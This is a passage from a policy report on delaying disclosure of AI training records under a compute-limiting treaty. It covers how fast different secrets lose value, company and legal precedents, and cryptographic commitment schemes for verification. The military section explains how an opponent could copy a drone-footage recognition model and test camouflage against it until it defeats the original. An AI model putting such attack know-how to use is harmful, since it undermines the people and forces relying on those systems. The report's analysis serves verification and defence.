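where C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the amount of training computation, all in arbitrary units. With A at 100 and T at 10, capability is 100, and doubling A changes nothing. With T at 150, the same doubling raises capability from 15,000 to 22,500. If progress worked like this, a state short of chips might gain nothing from a frontier recipe at first, but it could keep the recipe until it had more chips.

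The paper also suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. If that is right, a developer with few chips would tend to look for methods that need few. Its records could then be more useful to small groups than a richer company's records.

Mertens and colleagues found that methods matter most for smaller models. When they included small developers, the computation needed for a modest score had fallen about 8,000-fold in about two years. This seems to conflict with the hundredfold limit only because "small" refers to different sizes in the two studies. The limit applies to models that take around 10¹⁵ operations to train, whereas the smallest model from a major developer to reach that modest score took about 2.5 × 10²¹. A single chip could do that much work in 73 days at the rate used earlier for the sample treaty limit. Good methods can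 therefore make a large difference to a group with a few dozen chips, although perhaps not to someone with a laptop.

A small group could often skip this work by downloading an open-weight model. An old pretraining recipe is then less useful to the group, but other parts of the record may be more useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out post-training and inference methods, because a small team can apply them to a public model with few resources. They also point out that a thief who cannot use a method may sell it to someone who can. A disclosure meant for one weak recipient could therefore help a stronger one.

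The hardest case is a record made to prove that a developer kept dangerous biological data out of training. Publishing the filter that removes this data would be little safer after two years than at once, because the filter shows what the developer considered dangerous and will still be accurate when the model is obsolete. The more capable models that leading developers have built by then may not provide a defense either. Pilz and colleagues warn that some capabilities may favor attackers, since even a very capable protein predictor might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one.

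### Models in military service

An opponent in a war may only want to predict or defeat a model, not copy it. Suppose an army uses AI to pick out vehicles in drone footage. An opponent that knows the architecture and training data can build a similar system and test camouflage against it until something works. The same camouflage may then fool the original. This can happen for as long as the army relies on the original, even if it is poor by current commercial standards.

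Secrecy is a partial defense at best. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on AI systems partly by how much the attacker knows. As SC Media's *4 key takeaways from NIST's new guide on AI cyber threats* explains, a white-box attacker knows the system fully, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model and its data but can still mount some attacks. A training record would bring an opponent closer to white-box knowledge. How much that would help the opponent in battle depends on the system and on how many chances the opponent has to probe it.

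The danger lasts at least as long as the system is in use, so the end of training is a poor starting point for the delay. A model that takes six months to deploy and then serves for four years is in use until 54 months after training. If its details were disclosed 12 months after training, it would be exposed for its remaining three and a half years of service. The danger might continue even after the model is withdrawn if its replacement uses the same architecture or data and has the same weaknesses.

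Weapons can stay in service for decades, as the US Air Force's B-52 bombers have since 1955. But a weapon's software can change much sooner than its hardware. In a January memo, the Department of War (2026) said that it "cannot be working off models that are months or years old" and called for the latest models to reach its forces within 30 days of public release. It made this a primary criterion for buying models.

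The armed forces have also shown that they can replace a supplier within months. After a contract dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon began moving its classified systems to other companies' models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a senior official said in September that about 90% of the work had moved. These were commercial frontier models, some running on classified networks, so one company's training record can be both a trade secret and a military secret. If forces do replace such models every few months, the military reason for secrecy may end about as quickly as the commercial one.

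That is less likely for a model built into a missile or a vehicle. Its owner may have to retest the whole weapon before changing the model, and some weapons have no network connection to receive updates. The memo lists testing and certification among the obstacles officials must remove, which suggests that both still slow updates. The 30-day rule is also a target, and a department can meet it for office assistants while old models stay in its weapons.

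Governments can keep information secret for far longer than its commercial value would justify. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526 Classified National Security Information* (2009), an official who classifies information must set a date or event for declassification. If the official cannot determine an earlier one, the default is ten years, but the official can choose up to 25. Records of permanent historical value are normally declassified automatically after 25 years. Agencies can seek exemptions, generally for up to 50 years, for details whose release would impair the use of state-of-the-art technology in a US weapon system. Key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay classified even longer.

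The classification periods of ten and 25 years are 17 and 43 times the average seven-month gap between Chinese and American models. By the decay model in the previous section, even long-lived secrets would keep only 0.02% of their commercial value after ten years. However, the gap between models comes from test scores, whereas the classification periods are legal limits that have to cover everything from war plans to diplomatic cables. The order requires officials to declassify information as soon as it no longer meets the standard for secrecy, so the 25-year limit is not evidence that a military model stays useful, or vulnerable, for that long.

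The order applies only to information that the US government owns or controls, or that is produced by or for it, so it doesn't make every developer's records a state secret. It lets officials classify a collection of individually harmless items if the collection reveals something new, and a complete training record for a military model might qualify. Tying disclosure to an event instead of a date would suit such a model well, because disclosure could wait until the armed forces had withdrawn it.

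### Buildings, security and disputed data

An inspector who counts chips and reads power meters also learns something about the data center. A plan of its power supply, cooling and entrances could help a saboteur until the layout changes, so an old plan can be as sensitive as a new one, even if the developer has since trained several generations of models there.

Security measures are also slow to change. The strongest protections that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe include isolated facilities shielded against stray electronic signals, government-standard staff vetting, and close control of suppliers. They advise companies that may need such protection to start planning now, because full implementation might be years away. A record that exposed a weakness in these measures could remain useful to a thief for that long.

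American classification rules let agencies keep information secret beyond 25 years if it would reveal current vulnerabilities of installations or infrastructure relating to national security. The exemption depends on whether the vulnerability still exists, so age alone does not make the information safe to release. For a data center, a delay helps if the owner uses it to fix the weakness or rebuild the site. An inspector counting chips and hours has little need for details such as the guards' schedule, so the developer could leave many of them out of the record.

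Disputed training data is harder to leave out, because an inspector has to examine the data to check compliance with a rule about it. Belfield points out that disclosure could provide evidence for people suing a developer, and this applies however old the model is. Developers also reuse datasets in later models, so an old record can support a complaint about a current product.

Waiting may not reduce the legal risk of disclosing a training dataset. US copyright law gives an owner three years to sue after a claim arises, but many courts start counting when the owner discovers the copying or should have discovered it. Where that rule applies, a developer that discloses a secret dataset after two years could still be sued for another three years, rather than one. A court ruling, a license or a settlement would do more than waiting to make the dataset safe to disclose. Governments have little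 justification for keeping the dataset secret to limit this risk, at least in the United States, where the executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal violations of law or restrain competition.

### How each kind of detail ages

Nobody has measured how long each kind of secret keeps its value, so "measured" in the table refers only to the quantity named in the last column. The entries on who would gain and whether delay helps are all judgments, as are the aging estimates in rows marked as judgments.

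| Kind of detail | Who would gain most | How fast it ages | Does delay help? | Basis for the aging entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation totals and efficiency figures | Close rivals | Months | Yes | Measured: field-wide efficiency doubles in about five to eight months |
| Small training improvements | Rivals and developers further behind | Months to a few years | Usually | Measured: most tested components save less than a factor of two. Judgment: how long they last |
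| Fundamental architecture and scaling rules | Rivals with many chips | Years | Little | Measured: two ideas gave 88% of reconstructed gains to 2023, partly by extrapolation. Judgment: that future ideas will last as long |
| Post-training methods and scaffolding | Small groups with open-weight models | Months to years | Partly | Judgment |
| Filters for dangerous data | People seeking to cause harm | Very slowly | Little | Judgment |
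| Internals of a general-purpose military model | Military opponents | Months, if forces update it as planned | Yes, if it lasts until withdrawal | Judgment, from a 30-day policy target and one change of supplier |
| Internals of a model built into a weapon | Military opponents | Years, while the weapon uses it | Only if it lasts until withdrawal | Judgment |
| Data-center layout and security measures | Saboteurs and thieves | Years, until the owner changes them | Only if the owner changes them first | Judgment |
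| Legally disputed training data | Rights-holders | Until the dispute ends or claims expire | Little, and it may start the legal clock | Judgment |

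## What delays have AI companies and governments already chosen?

Some AI companies already publish old methods or give away old models, and some governments set dates by which developers must hand over training details. These choices are indirect evidence of how long the secrets matter to the people who hold them. They are easy to misread, because a company may delay a release for other reasons, and it tends to start with the releases that do it the least harm.

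### DeepMind's six-month embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former employees, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a passage from the report, which said that "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* gives six months as the maximum wait and adds that DeepMind blocks some papers altogether, including ones with sensitive information about its Gemini models.

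An embargo on a paper probably starts later than a disclosure delay would, so the length of DeepMind's embargo may not be its estimate of how long a method stays valuable, even though followers take about that long to match a leading model. If researchers found a method in January, used it in a training run that ended in June and finished writing it up in September, a six-month embargo would delay the paper until the following March, nine months after the run ended and 14 months after the discovery.

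The embargo also doesn't cover ideas that DeepMind never intends to publish. One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". The transformer was by far the largest source of efficiency gains in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues. If DeepMind would now keep such an idea to itself indefinitely, the six-month delay applies to its less important ideas.

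Even a published paper may describe a secret that still has value. Publishing improves a company's reputation and makes it easier to hire researchers, so the company should publish once those benefits exceed the secret's remaining value. For example, a secret might be worth 100 units to its owner at first and lose half its value every six months. A company that gains 50 units from publishing should then wait six months, and one that gains 12.5 should wait 18, although the secret loses value at the same rate for both. Under a treaty, disclosure would also give access to a rival state's records, which might be worth far more than a well-received paper, but the government would get most of that benefit and the company would bear the loss.

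Some of the delays had little to do with protecting methods. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions papers that DeepMind held back because they showed Google's models performing worse, and others that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. According to Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind defends its policy by saying that early vetting saves wasted effort by telling researchers what they will be able to publish, and that the company still publishes hundreds of papers a year. A round figure like six months could easily be an administrative habit, so although it is reasonable evidence that DeepMind values a head start of several months, it is poor evidence that DeepMind would not want a longer one.

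### Researchers who change jobs

DeepMind also uses non-compete agreements to make some employees wait before joining a rival after they leave. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some DeepMind employees in Britain had these agreements. Six months was common for developers working on Gemini, and some senior researchers had agreed to a year. DeepMind kept paying them during the wait.

A rival that hires one of these people gets know-how that is six or 12 months old, so the arrangement is something like delayed disclosure to a single competitor. The arrangement costs the company money, so it may be better evidence than an embargo. But a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on a training run can easily pay a researcher to stay at home for a year, even to protect a minor secret. The arrangement also keeps a skilled person away from rivals, which would be useful even if that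 person knew no secrets.

A researcher changing jobs also reveals less than an inspection would. When a non-compete ends, the researcher may join another company but normally still has a duty of confidentiality. The researcher also leaves without the code, data and experiment logs that an inspector would want to see. DeepMind might accept a former employee taking what they remember to a rival after a year and still refuse to show the rival its files.

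The law limits these periods too. English courts enforce a non-compete only if it goes no further than is reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate business interest, so a company that asks for several years may get no protection. California courts don't enforce non-competes against ordinary employees, so a researcher there can leave OpenAI and join Anthropic almost immediately. Both companies have remained at the frontier despite this, perhaps because the ideas researchers remember do limited damage, or because the leading companies all lose about as much as they gain. Losses and gains from leaks between countries might not balance in the same way.

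### Old Grok weights

In February 2025 Elon Musk said that the general approach at his company, xAI, was to release the weights of one version of its model, Grok, once the next was fully out. He expected Grok 3 to be mature enough within a few months, and xAI would then release Grok 2. In early August he promised the weights for the following week. xAI released them on August 23, about a year after Grok 2's launch, and Musk then said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, or roughly a year after its launch. xAI had released the first Grok's weights sooner, in March 2024, five months after pretraining ended.

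Tying release to the successor's launch makes sense because the old model will earn little after that, but it lets the developer control the timing. A wait of "a few months" became six, and "next week" became more than two weeks. Such delays hardly matter when a company is giving something away, but an inspected party could use the same freedom to put off an unwelcome audit, since it decides when a new model counts as fully released.

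xAI's releases suggest that the company expects a finished model to be commercially useful for about a year or less. They show little about how long it values its training methods, because the weights reveal a model's architecture but do not come with the dataset, the filtering code or the training schedule. xAI apparently still saw some value in the old weights, since the license for Grok 2 forbids using it to train other large AI models.

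### New figures and old recipes

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently disclosed facts with almost no delay. The chart that Pachocki published on November 22, 2026 covers 13 models, from GPT-3.5, which was four years old by then, to a model that OpenAI had not yet released. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) explains that OpenAI measured the loss of each model on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of training.

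Kaplan replied "in kind" 12 days later with a loss curve that begins with Claude 1, from March 2023. It ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model has a loss of 0.225, compared with 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude then on sale. It scores 186.3 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. Competitors thus learned how far ahead Anthropic's private work was only weeks after it gained that lead.

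Some of the older figures would have been valuable to competitors if they had come out sooner. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost identical losses, at about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index and o1 scores 142.5. Nearly all of o1's advantage must therefore have come from training after pretraining. With these figures, competitors could have learned in September 2024, when o1-preview came out, that they didn't need a better pretrained model to build a reasoning model. OpenAI published the figures 26 months later, long after competitors could learn the same thing from DeepSeek's account of R1.

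*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that the same record showed little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A rival could have used that knowledge in 2024 to decide where to assign its own researchers. By late 2026 it was mostly of historical interest, because OpenAI's pretraining had begun to improve again with GPT-5.3.

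A loss figure leaves out the data, architecture and training schedule behind the result. It is also hard to compare between companies, because they use different test text and split text into fragments in different ways, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. OpenAI's unreleased model has a loss of 0.732 on OpenAI's code, but this doesn't show whether it is better or worse than Anthropic's model at 0.225. A rival mainly learns each company's rate of progress, which is useful for planning but of little help in building anything.

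Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations is even vaguer because it gives no total for any of them. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls this very bad news for agreements that rely on checking computation. Vladimir Nesov replies there that the largest models could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models. To verify the sample treaty limit of 10²⁶ operations, an inspector would need the same claim about every model, with evidence for it.

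Anthropic had released this kind of fact before, and more quickly. Willison (2025) recorded that by March 2, 2025, six days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet went on sale, Anthropic had told a writer that it was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic apparently discloses upper limits on computation freely, so its release of one in 2026 is weak evidence of how long sensitive details stay sensitive.

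Anthropic also had a policy reason to disclose. 机器之心 notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ operations to decide which models count as frontier models, and that Anthropic has argued since June 2026 that the threshold for large developers should be 10²⁵. Its disclosure supports that argument by showing that most of the year's Claude models fall below 10²⁶. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also had a policy aim in mind, as he hoped the figures would lead the industry to agree on common limits.

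Anthropic withheld other recent information. On November 5, a month before Kaplan's post, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the purpose was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The post and the report both concerned work only weeks or months old, so age cannot explain why Anthropic released one set of facts and redacted the other. A likelier explanation is how useful the facts would be to a competitor. Developers' current practice therefore supports early disclosure of figures more than late disclosure of recipes.

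### xAI against California

xAI's lawsuit against a California law, AB 2013, is the most public argument that training secrets keep their value. The law requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a summary of their training data on 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, how many data points they contain, how the developer cleaned them, and when it collected and first used them. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) explains that developers must post the summary before Californians get access to a new system or a substantial update, with no waiting period. The law also covers systems released since January 2022. The deadline for those was January 1, 2026, four years after the oldest of them came out.

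xAI sued three days before the deadline. Its complaint called training datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", Bloomberg Government reported in *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The later motion to block the law said that it "hands competitors a roadmap", in the words quoted by Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. On appeal xAI has added that even a partial list of its sources could tip off rivals about what to collect for their own models.

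xAI's behavior is roughly consistent with its claim about how much the law would harm it, though a company trying to stop a law has reason to exaggerate the harm. xAI released the weights of Grok 2 four months before it sued, but still objected to describing its data in more than general terms. This would make sense if weights lose their value as the model becomes outdated, while the data is also used to train later versions. Fear of copyright lawsuits would explain the behavior equally well.

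Other developers had less trouble with the law. OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries, as Julius Hattingh notes in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. OpenAI's summary lists only broad groups, such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data, and says that collection began around 2018. A rival would learn almost nothing from this. xAI posted a short summary the day after it sued and said it revealed no trade secrets. The company objects to how much more the state might demand, and an appeal judge, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where that power would end.

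On March 4, 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. xAI had argued that forced disclosure would take its property without compensation, so it had to show that it had trade secrets to lose. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found the company's account too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI had conceded that many companies' datasets overlap, and it had not alleged that its own were unique or unusual in size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.

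xAI's free-speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal thought the summaries probably counted as commercial speech because they help customers choose between products, and the state can regulate commercial speech more easily than other speech. xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning this point, but a court must find success likely before it blocks a law this early in a case. Bernal also found too little evidence in the record to support xAI's claim that the law was vague, and noted that the company used "dataset", a word it called unclear, throughout its own complaint.

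The appeal court heard arguments on November 18, 2026 and had published no decision by November 28, so the law remains in force. Bernal's ruling shows that a general claim of secrecy may fail when a judge asks for details, though providing them is risky for a developer if those details are the secret. The ruling does not settle whether training data stays valuable for years.

In a second case, xAI accused OpenAI of getting trade secrets from former xAI employees. A federal judge dismissed the suit in June 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. The judge did not have to decide what the information was worth or how long it would stay valuable.

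### Timing rules in law

Legislators have mostly protected secrets by limiting who sees them, or in how much detail, and have rarely used delay. The clearest case is the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request. The documentation covers the architecture, the number of weights, the training methods, the reasons for the main design choices, the origin and preparation of the data, and the computation used. An inspector checking a limit on training computation would want much the same information. Regulators must keep trade secrets confidential, but they can request the documentation while those secrets are still current. If a model's training computation reaches 10²⁵ operations, the developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks, or earlier if it knows that the model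 will reach that threshold.

The public gets much less. A developer must publish a summary of the training data by the time it puts the model on the EU market. In the Commission's template, the developer gives the size of the data in broad ranges and names the websites that supplied the most scraped text, but does not have to list individual works.

California's SB 53, which is mainly about safety, requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model before or when they deploy it. The largest developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in that report. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Developers must usually report dangerous incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

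| Legal duty | When it falls due | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | When regulators ask | Regulators, in confidence |
| EU notice of a model above 10²⁵ operations | Within two weeks | European Commission |
| EU summary of training data | By the time the model goes on the market | The public |
| SB 53 report on a frontier model | By deployment | The public, with redactions |
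| SB 53 summary of risks from internal use | Normally every three months | State emergency office |
| AB 2013 summary of training data | Before public access | The public |

One provision of SB 53 comes close to delayed disclosure. A developer may redact trade secrets from what it publishes, but it must keep the full text for five years and describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secrets. The law sets no date for disclosing the full text. Legislators evidently thought someone might need it years later, but they did not assume it would be harmless after five years.

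The laws make broad exceptions for military work. The EU act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. AB 2013 exempts models built for those purposes if only federal bodies can use them. Governments have thus required early disclosure from commercial developers but exempted the models that a rival state would most want to inspect, so a treaty could not simply copy these rules.

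China's draft export controls of October 2026 would exempt technology that is already public, regardless of its age. American export rules also exempt most published technology. A company can therefore exempt a method by publishing it. A training record that a developer showed only to a foreign inspector would still be unpublished, however old it was, and could presumably need an export license. Two governments that agreed to inspect each other's developers after a delay might first have to change their own export laws.

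## How can a developer be bound today to facts it reveals later?

A duty to keep records, like the one in California's SB 53, does not by itself stop a developer from changing them. A developer that violated a treaty would have good reason to do so. Suppose it trains a model with 400 billion weights on 45 trillion tokens. This takes 1.08 × 10²⁶ operations by the usual approximation, 8% more than the sample limit of 10²⁶. If an inspector sees the logs six months later, the developer has time to change 45 trillion to 40 trillion and adjust the related files so that the run appears to comply.

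A promise to disclose training details later is worth little unless the developer first commits to a fixed record of them. If the record were a sheet of paper, the developer could leave it with the inspector in a sealed envelope, provided both sides trusted the seal. A cryptographic commitment serves the same purpose for any amount of data without relying on a physical seal.

### Hashes and commitments

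A cryptographic hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, often 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. With a sound function, nobody can feasibly find two files that share a hash. For a 256-bit hash, trying files at random until two matched would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) put the speed of a specialized chip at 200 trillion hashes a second. At that speed, a million chips would need about 54 billion years.

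A developer can use a hash function to commit to a record as follows:

1. The developer picks a long random number, r, and keeps it secret.
2. It joins r to the record, m, and computes the hash of both, c = H(r, m).
3. It gives c to the inspector, who notes the date.
4. When the delay ends, it hands over r and m.
5. The inspector computes H(r, m) and compares the result with c. If they match, the developer has not changed the record since step 3.

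The commitment is *hiding* if the inspector can learn nothing about the record from c. It is *binding* if the developer cannot find a different record that also matches c.

The random number r keeps the record hidden. Suppose the record is only a token count, rounded to a tenth of a trillion and known to lie between 1 and 100 trillion. Without r, an inspector could hash all of the possible records, fewer than 1,000, in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. If r is a random 256-bit number, the inspector would have to guess it as well. The developer must keep r as carefully as the record itself, because nobody can open the commitment without it.

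Cankaya and colleagues address a similar problem. When a model's answer leaves a data center one token at a time in standard packaging, each packet may have only about 200,000 possible contents, one for each token in the model's vocabulary. They calculate that a single chip working for a month could recover ordinary text of up to about seven tokens from its hash. They propose putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together.

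Anthropic already uses commitments to delay disclosure of software flaws, though not of training details. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues published hashes of reports on unrepaired flaws. They promised to publish each report within 135 days of notifying the party responsible for the software. By November 2, the ledger on Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026) had 7,349 entries. At first an entry shows only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the flaw's severity once the software's maintainers have the report, and the project's name when the waiting period ends.

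Anthropic takes the commitment date from its own records, and that date can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash. An inspector would need stricter dating. Under a treaty, the commitment date should be the day the inspector received the hash.

### Opening one page of a large record

If a developer made a single hash of its whole training record, it would later have to reveal all of the record or none of it. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, lets it reveal one page at a time.

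For a record of four pages, the developer hashes each page, then hashes the results for pages 1 and 2 together and does the same for pages 3 and 4. It then hashes those two results together to get the root, which is all the inspector receives. To open page 4, the developer shows the page, the hash of page 3 and the combined hash for pages 1 and 2. The inspector can then recompute the root without seeing the other three pages. Doubling the number of pages adds only one hash to this proof, so a page from a million-page record needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

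Each page also needs its own random number, because opening page 4 reveals the hash of page 3. If page 3 contained only a token count, the inspector could guess the count in the way described above.

### A treaty declaration that opens in stages

Nuclear negotiators face a similar problem. The United States has asked North Korea to declare where its nuclear weapons and facilities are and what they contain, but such a declaration could serve as a list of targets if the talks failed. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes that North Korea commit to a full declaration at the start and reveal its contents one site at a time.

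The scheme lays a grid of 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart, over the map and gives each point an entry in a hash tree. Perhaps 100 to 200 entries would describe a site, and each of the others would commit North Korea to the claim that there is nothing at that point. North Korea would hand over only the root of the tree, and the United States could not tell from it which entries were empty.

The entry for a site has layers of its own. The outer layer gives the facility's type, location and status, along with a hash of an inner layer. The inner layer lists the warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium at the site, and North Korea could keep it closed until just before an inspection. The outer layer also includes two random numbers. North Korea chooses one to keep the contents hidden, and the inspectors supply the other, which proves that North Korea made the entry after receiving that number.

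North Korea would first stop producing weapons material and agree not to move items between sites. It would then open an entry in its declaration, and American inspectors would visit the site, compare what they found with the entry and tag the items. Each match would give the United States more reason to trust the entries that were still closed, though matches at sites it already knew about would be weak evidence about hidden ones. Philippe and colleagues note that choosing sites at random would give the United States more confidence, while North Korea might prefer to start with known sites.

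The scheme also discourages omissions, because North Korea would have to commit to an answer for every point on the map before knowing where the United States would ask. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it would name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to prove what it had committed to at that point. Inspectors would visit a declared site when its turn came, but an empty entry would lead to a special inspection. The parties would presumably have to ration such questions, since enough of them would reveal the whole map, and North Korea would learn something from each one about what American intelligence has seen.

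A state's stock of weapons changes, so Philippe and colleagues also describe commitments made at regular intervals. The state signs each commitment and includes a hash of the previous one, which binds the state to its whole history of declarations. A training record grows every day, so it would need the same kind of chain.

Rivals may also distrust each other's hash functions. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining two functions, one chosen by each side, so that the result is secure if either function is. Older functions can also fail. For example, researchers have produced two different PDF files with the same hash under a function called SHA-1, years after experts first expected it. If doubts arose about a function during a long delay, the parties could commit to the same records again with a newer one.

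### What a developer would commit

Philippe and colleagues do not discuss AI, so applying their scheme to a training run is an inference. The developer would need to commit to at least four kinds of record.

| Record | What the developer hashes | When | What it could help to check later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code versions | Training code and settings, including every change | Before the run and at each change | Which methods it used |
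| Data | Each file, and the order in which training uses it | Before the run and as training proceeds | The quantity of data and any ban on its contents |
| Saved model states | Weights, with the figures needed to resume training | At regular intervals, such as hourly | Whether this code and data produced this model |
| Chip hours | The job on each chip in each hour, including "idle" | Hourly | Total computation and unexplained work |

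Several projects already commit to parts of this list. In the *OVIG* (2026) design, the trainer fixes the starting model, the dataset and the training rules before work begins, and publishes only the tree roots of the large files. *AIBoMGen* (2026) is working software that signs and hashes the dataset, model and results of a training job, so far for tasks such as classifying images. Scher and Thiergart suggest making records less dependent on the developer's word by having each chip occasionally save a hash of the weights in its own memory and, ideally, sign it. They estimate this is one to five years away.

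A developer can commit to a grid of chip-hours instead of a map grid. A data center with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year. A tree with an entry for each would take about 56 gigabytes, and opening one entry would need 30 hashes. If a power meter showed heavy use at three in the morning, the inspector could ask for some of the entries for that hour, and the developer would already have committed to its answers. Unlike a map, which covers every place in a country, this grid covers only the chips that the inspector knows about, so finding an undeclared data center would take other methods.

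A run's entry could have layers too. The outer layer could give the total number of operations, which developers have sometimes disclosed within days. A deeper layer could hold the model's size and the quantity of data, and the deepest could hold the code and the dataset. The developer would commit to all the layers at the same time but could open each after a different delay.

### Hashing traffic at the boundary

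A developer that commits only at the end of a 100-day run has 100 days to fabricate its record of the run. Committing more often leaves less time to do this, and two designs from 2026 automate the commitments while the machines are running.

Cankaya and colleagues would put a device on every cable connecting a data center to the outside world. The device hashes the traffic in both directions and sends the inspector only the hashes, over a separate optical fiber. The operator keeps the original data and must produce any part the inspector later asks to have checked. Neither side would trust a device built by the other, so the design uses passive splitters, which divide the light in a fiber between two receivers. This lets the operator confirm that the hashes are correct and that nothing else reaches the inspector. The device also standardizes the timing and labels of the traffic, since an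 operator could otherwise hide messages in them.

The hashes cover what enters and leaves the building, which is mostly users' requests and the model's answers. They do not record the steps of a training run inside it. They would still be relevant to secret training, because the developer would normally want to get the model or its results out of the building. Cankaya and colleagues are also working on taps for the network between the chips.

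The storage needs are large but affordable. For 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that the inspector would receive at most 200 petabytes (200 million gigabytes) of hashes a year, and the operator would have to keep 1,260 petabytes of traffic. The operator's disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. This assumes that every token travels in its own packet and that each packet is hashed separately. Hashing 100 packets together would reduce the inspector's storage to two petabytes a year. With a six-month delay, the operator would have to keep at least the last six months of traffic.

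The device exists only as a design and a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. The data center in the example would send out about 8,000 times as much. Other engineers have built equipment that filters traffic at more than 100 gigabits a second, so speed may be a smaller obstacle than ensuring the building has no other way to communicate.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also relies on network taps and separates the capture of evidence from its evaluation. That separation would suit delayed disclosure, because the parties would have to install the taps before a run but could use the delay to agree on how to examine the captured evidence.

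### A transcript of training steps

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside training and writes an entry for each update of the weights. Each entry contains a hash of the data used in that step and compact fingerprints of the model before and after. It also includes a hash of the previous entry, so changing one entry would break the link to the next. The program signs each entry with a single-use key. It also reruns a small random share of the steps, 1% in most of the tests, to check that the declared procedure gives the recorded result.

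Liu and Sharma built this system and tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Training the largest model on two chips took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The model in the treaty example would be about 200 times larger. The transcript grows with the model, although a checker can read it as it arrives without storing it all.

The transcript reveals too much to be shared before the delay ends. It includes a simple hash of every short sequence of tokens in the training data, so people can check whether a particular passage was used. These hashes would help an inspector enforce a ban on certain texts, though only where the wording was identical. But a rival with a copy of the transcript could also use them to test which known datasets the developer had used. The developer should therefore keep the transcript to itself during the delay and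 regularly send the inspector only a hash of the latest entry. The present system instead sends the whole transcript to a website for checking.

A state would also have reason to doubt the recording program. It runs on the trainer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume the trainer cannot copy or alter its disguised code. They built the system for a public leaderboard of research results, where that assumption may be good enough. A government defending a secret project could put much more effort into breaking the system.

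*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a related system for customers who pay a company to fine-tune its private model. During fine-tuning, the company stores intermediate results and sends the customer hashes of them. The customer later chooses parts to check, and a sealed area of a processor recomputes them without showing the customer any weights. An inspector would start with less knowledge than this customer, who supplies the data and chooses the settings.

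A developer could in principle avoid disclosure altogether by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation followed a rule without revealing its private inputs. Hashing takes little enough computation to use now, but these proofs still take a great deal. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one step of a limited kind of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue that such proofs are possible for frontier training, but Liu and Sharma describe that proposal as a formal sketch that needs dedicated hardware.

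### Unchanged does not mean true

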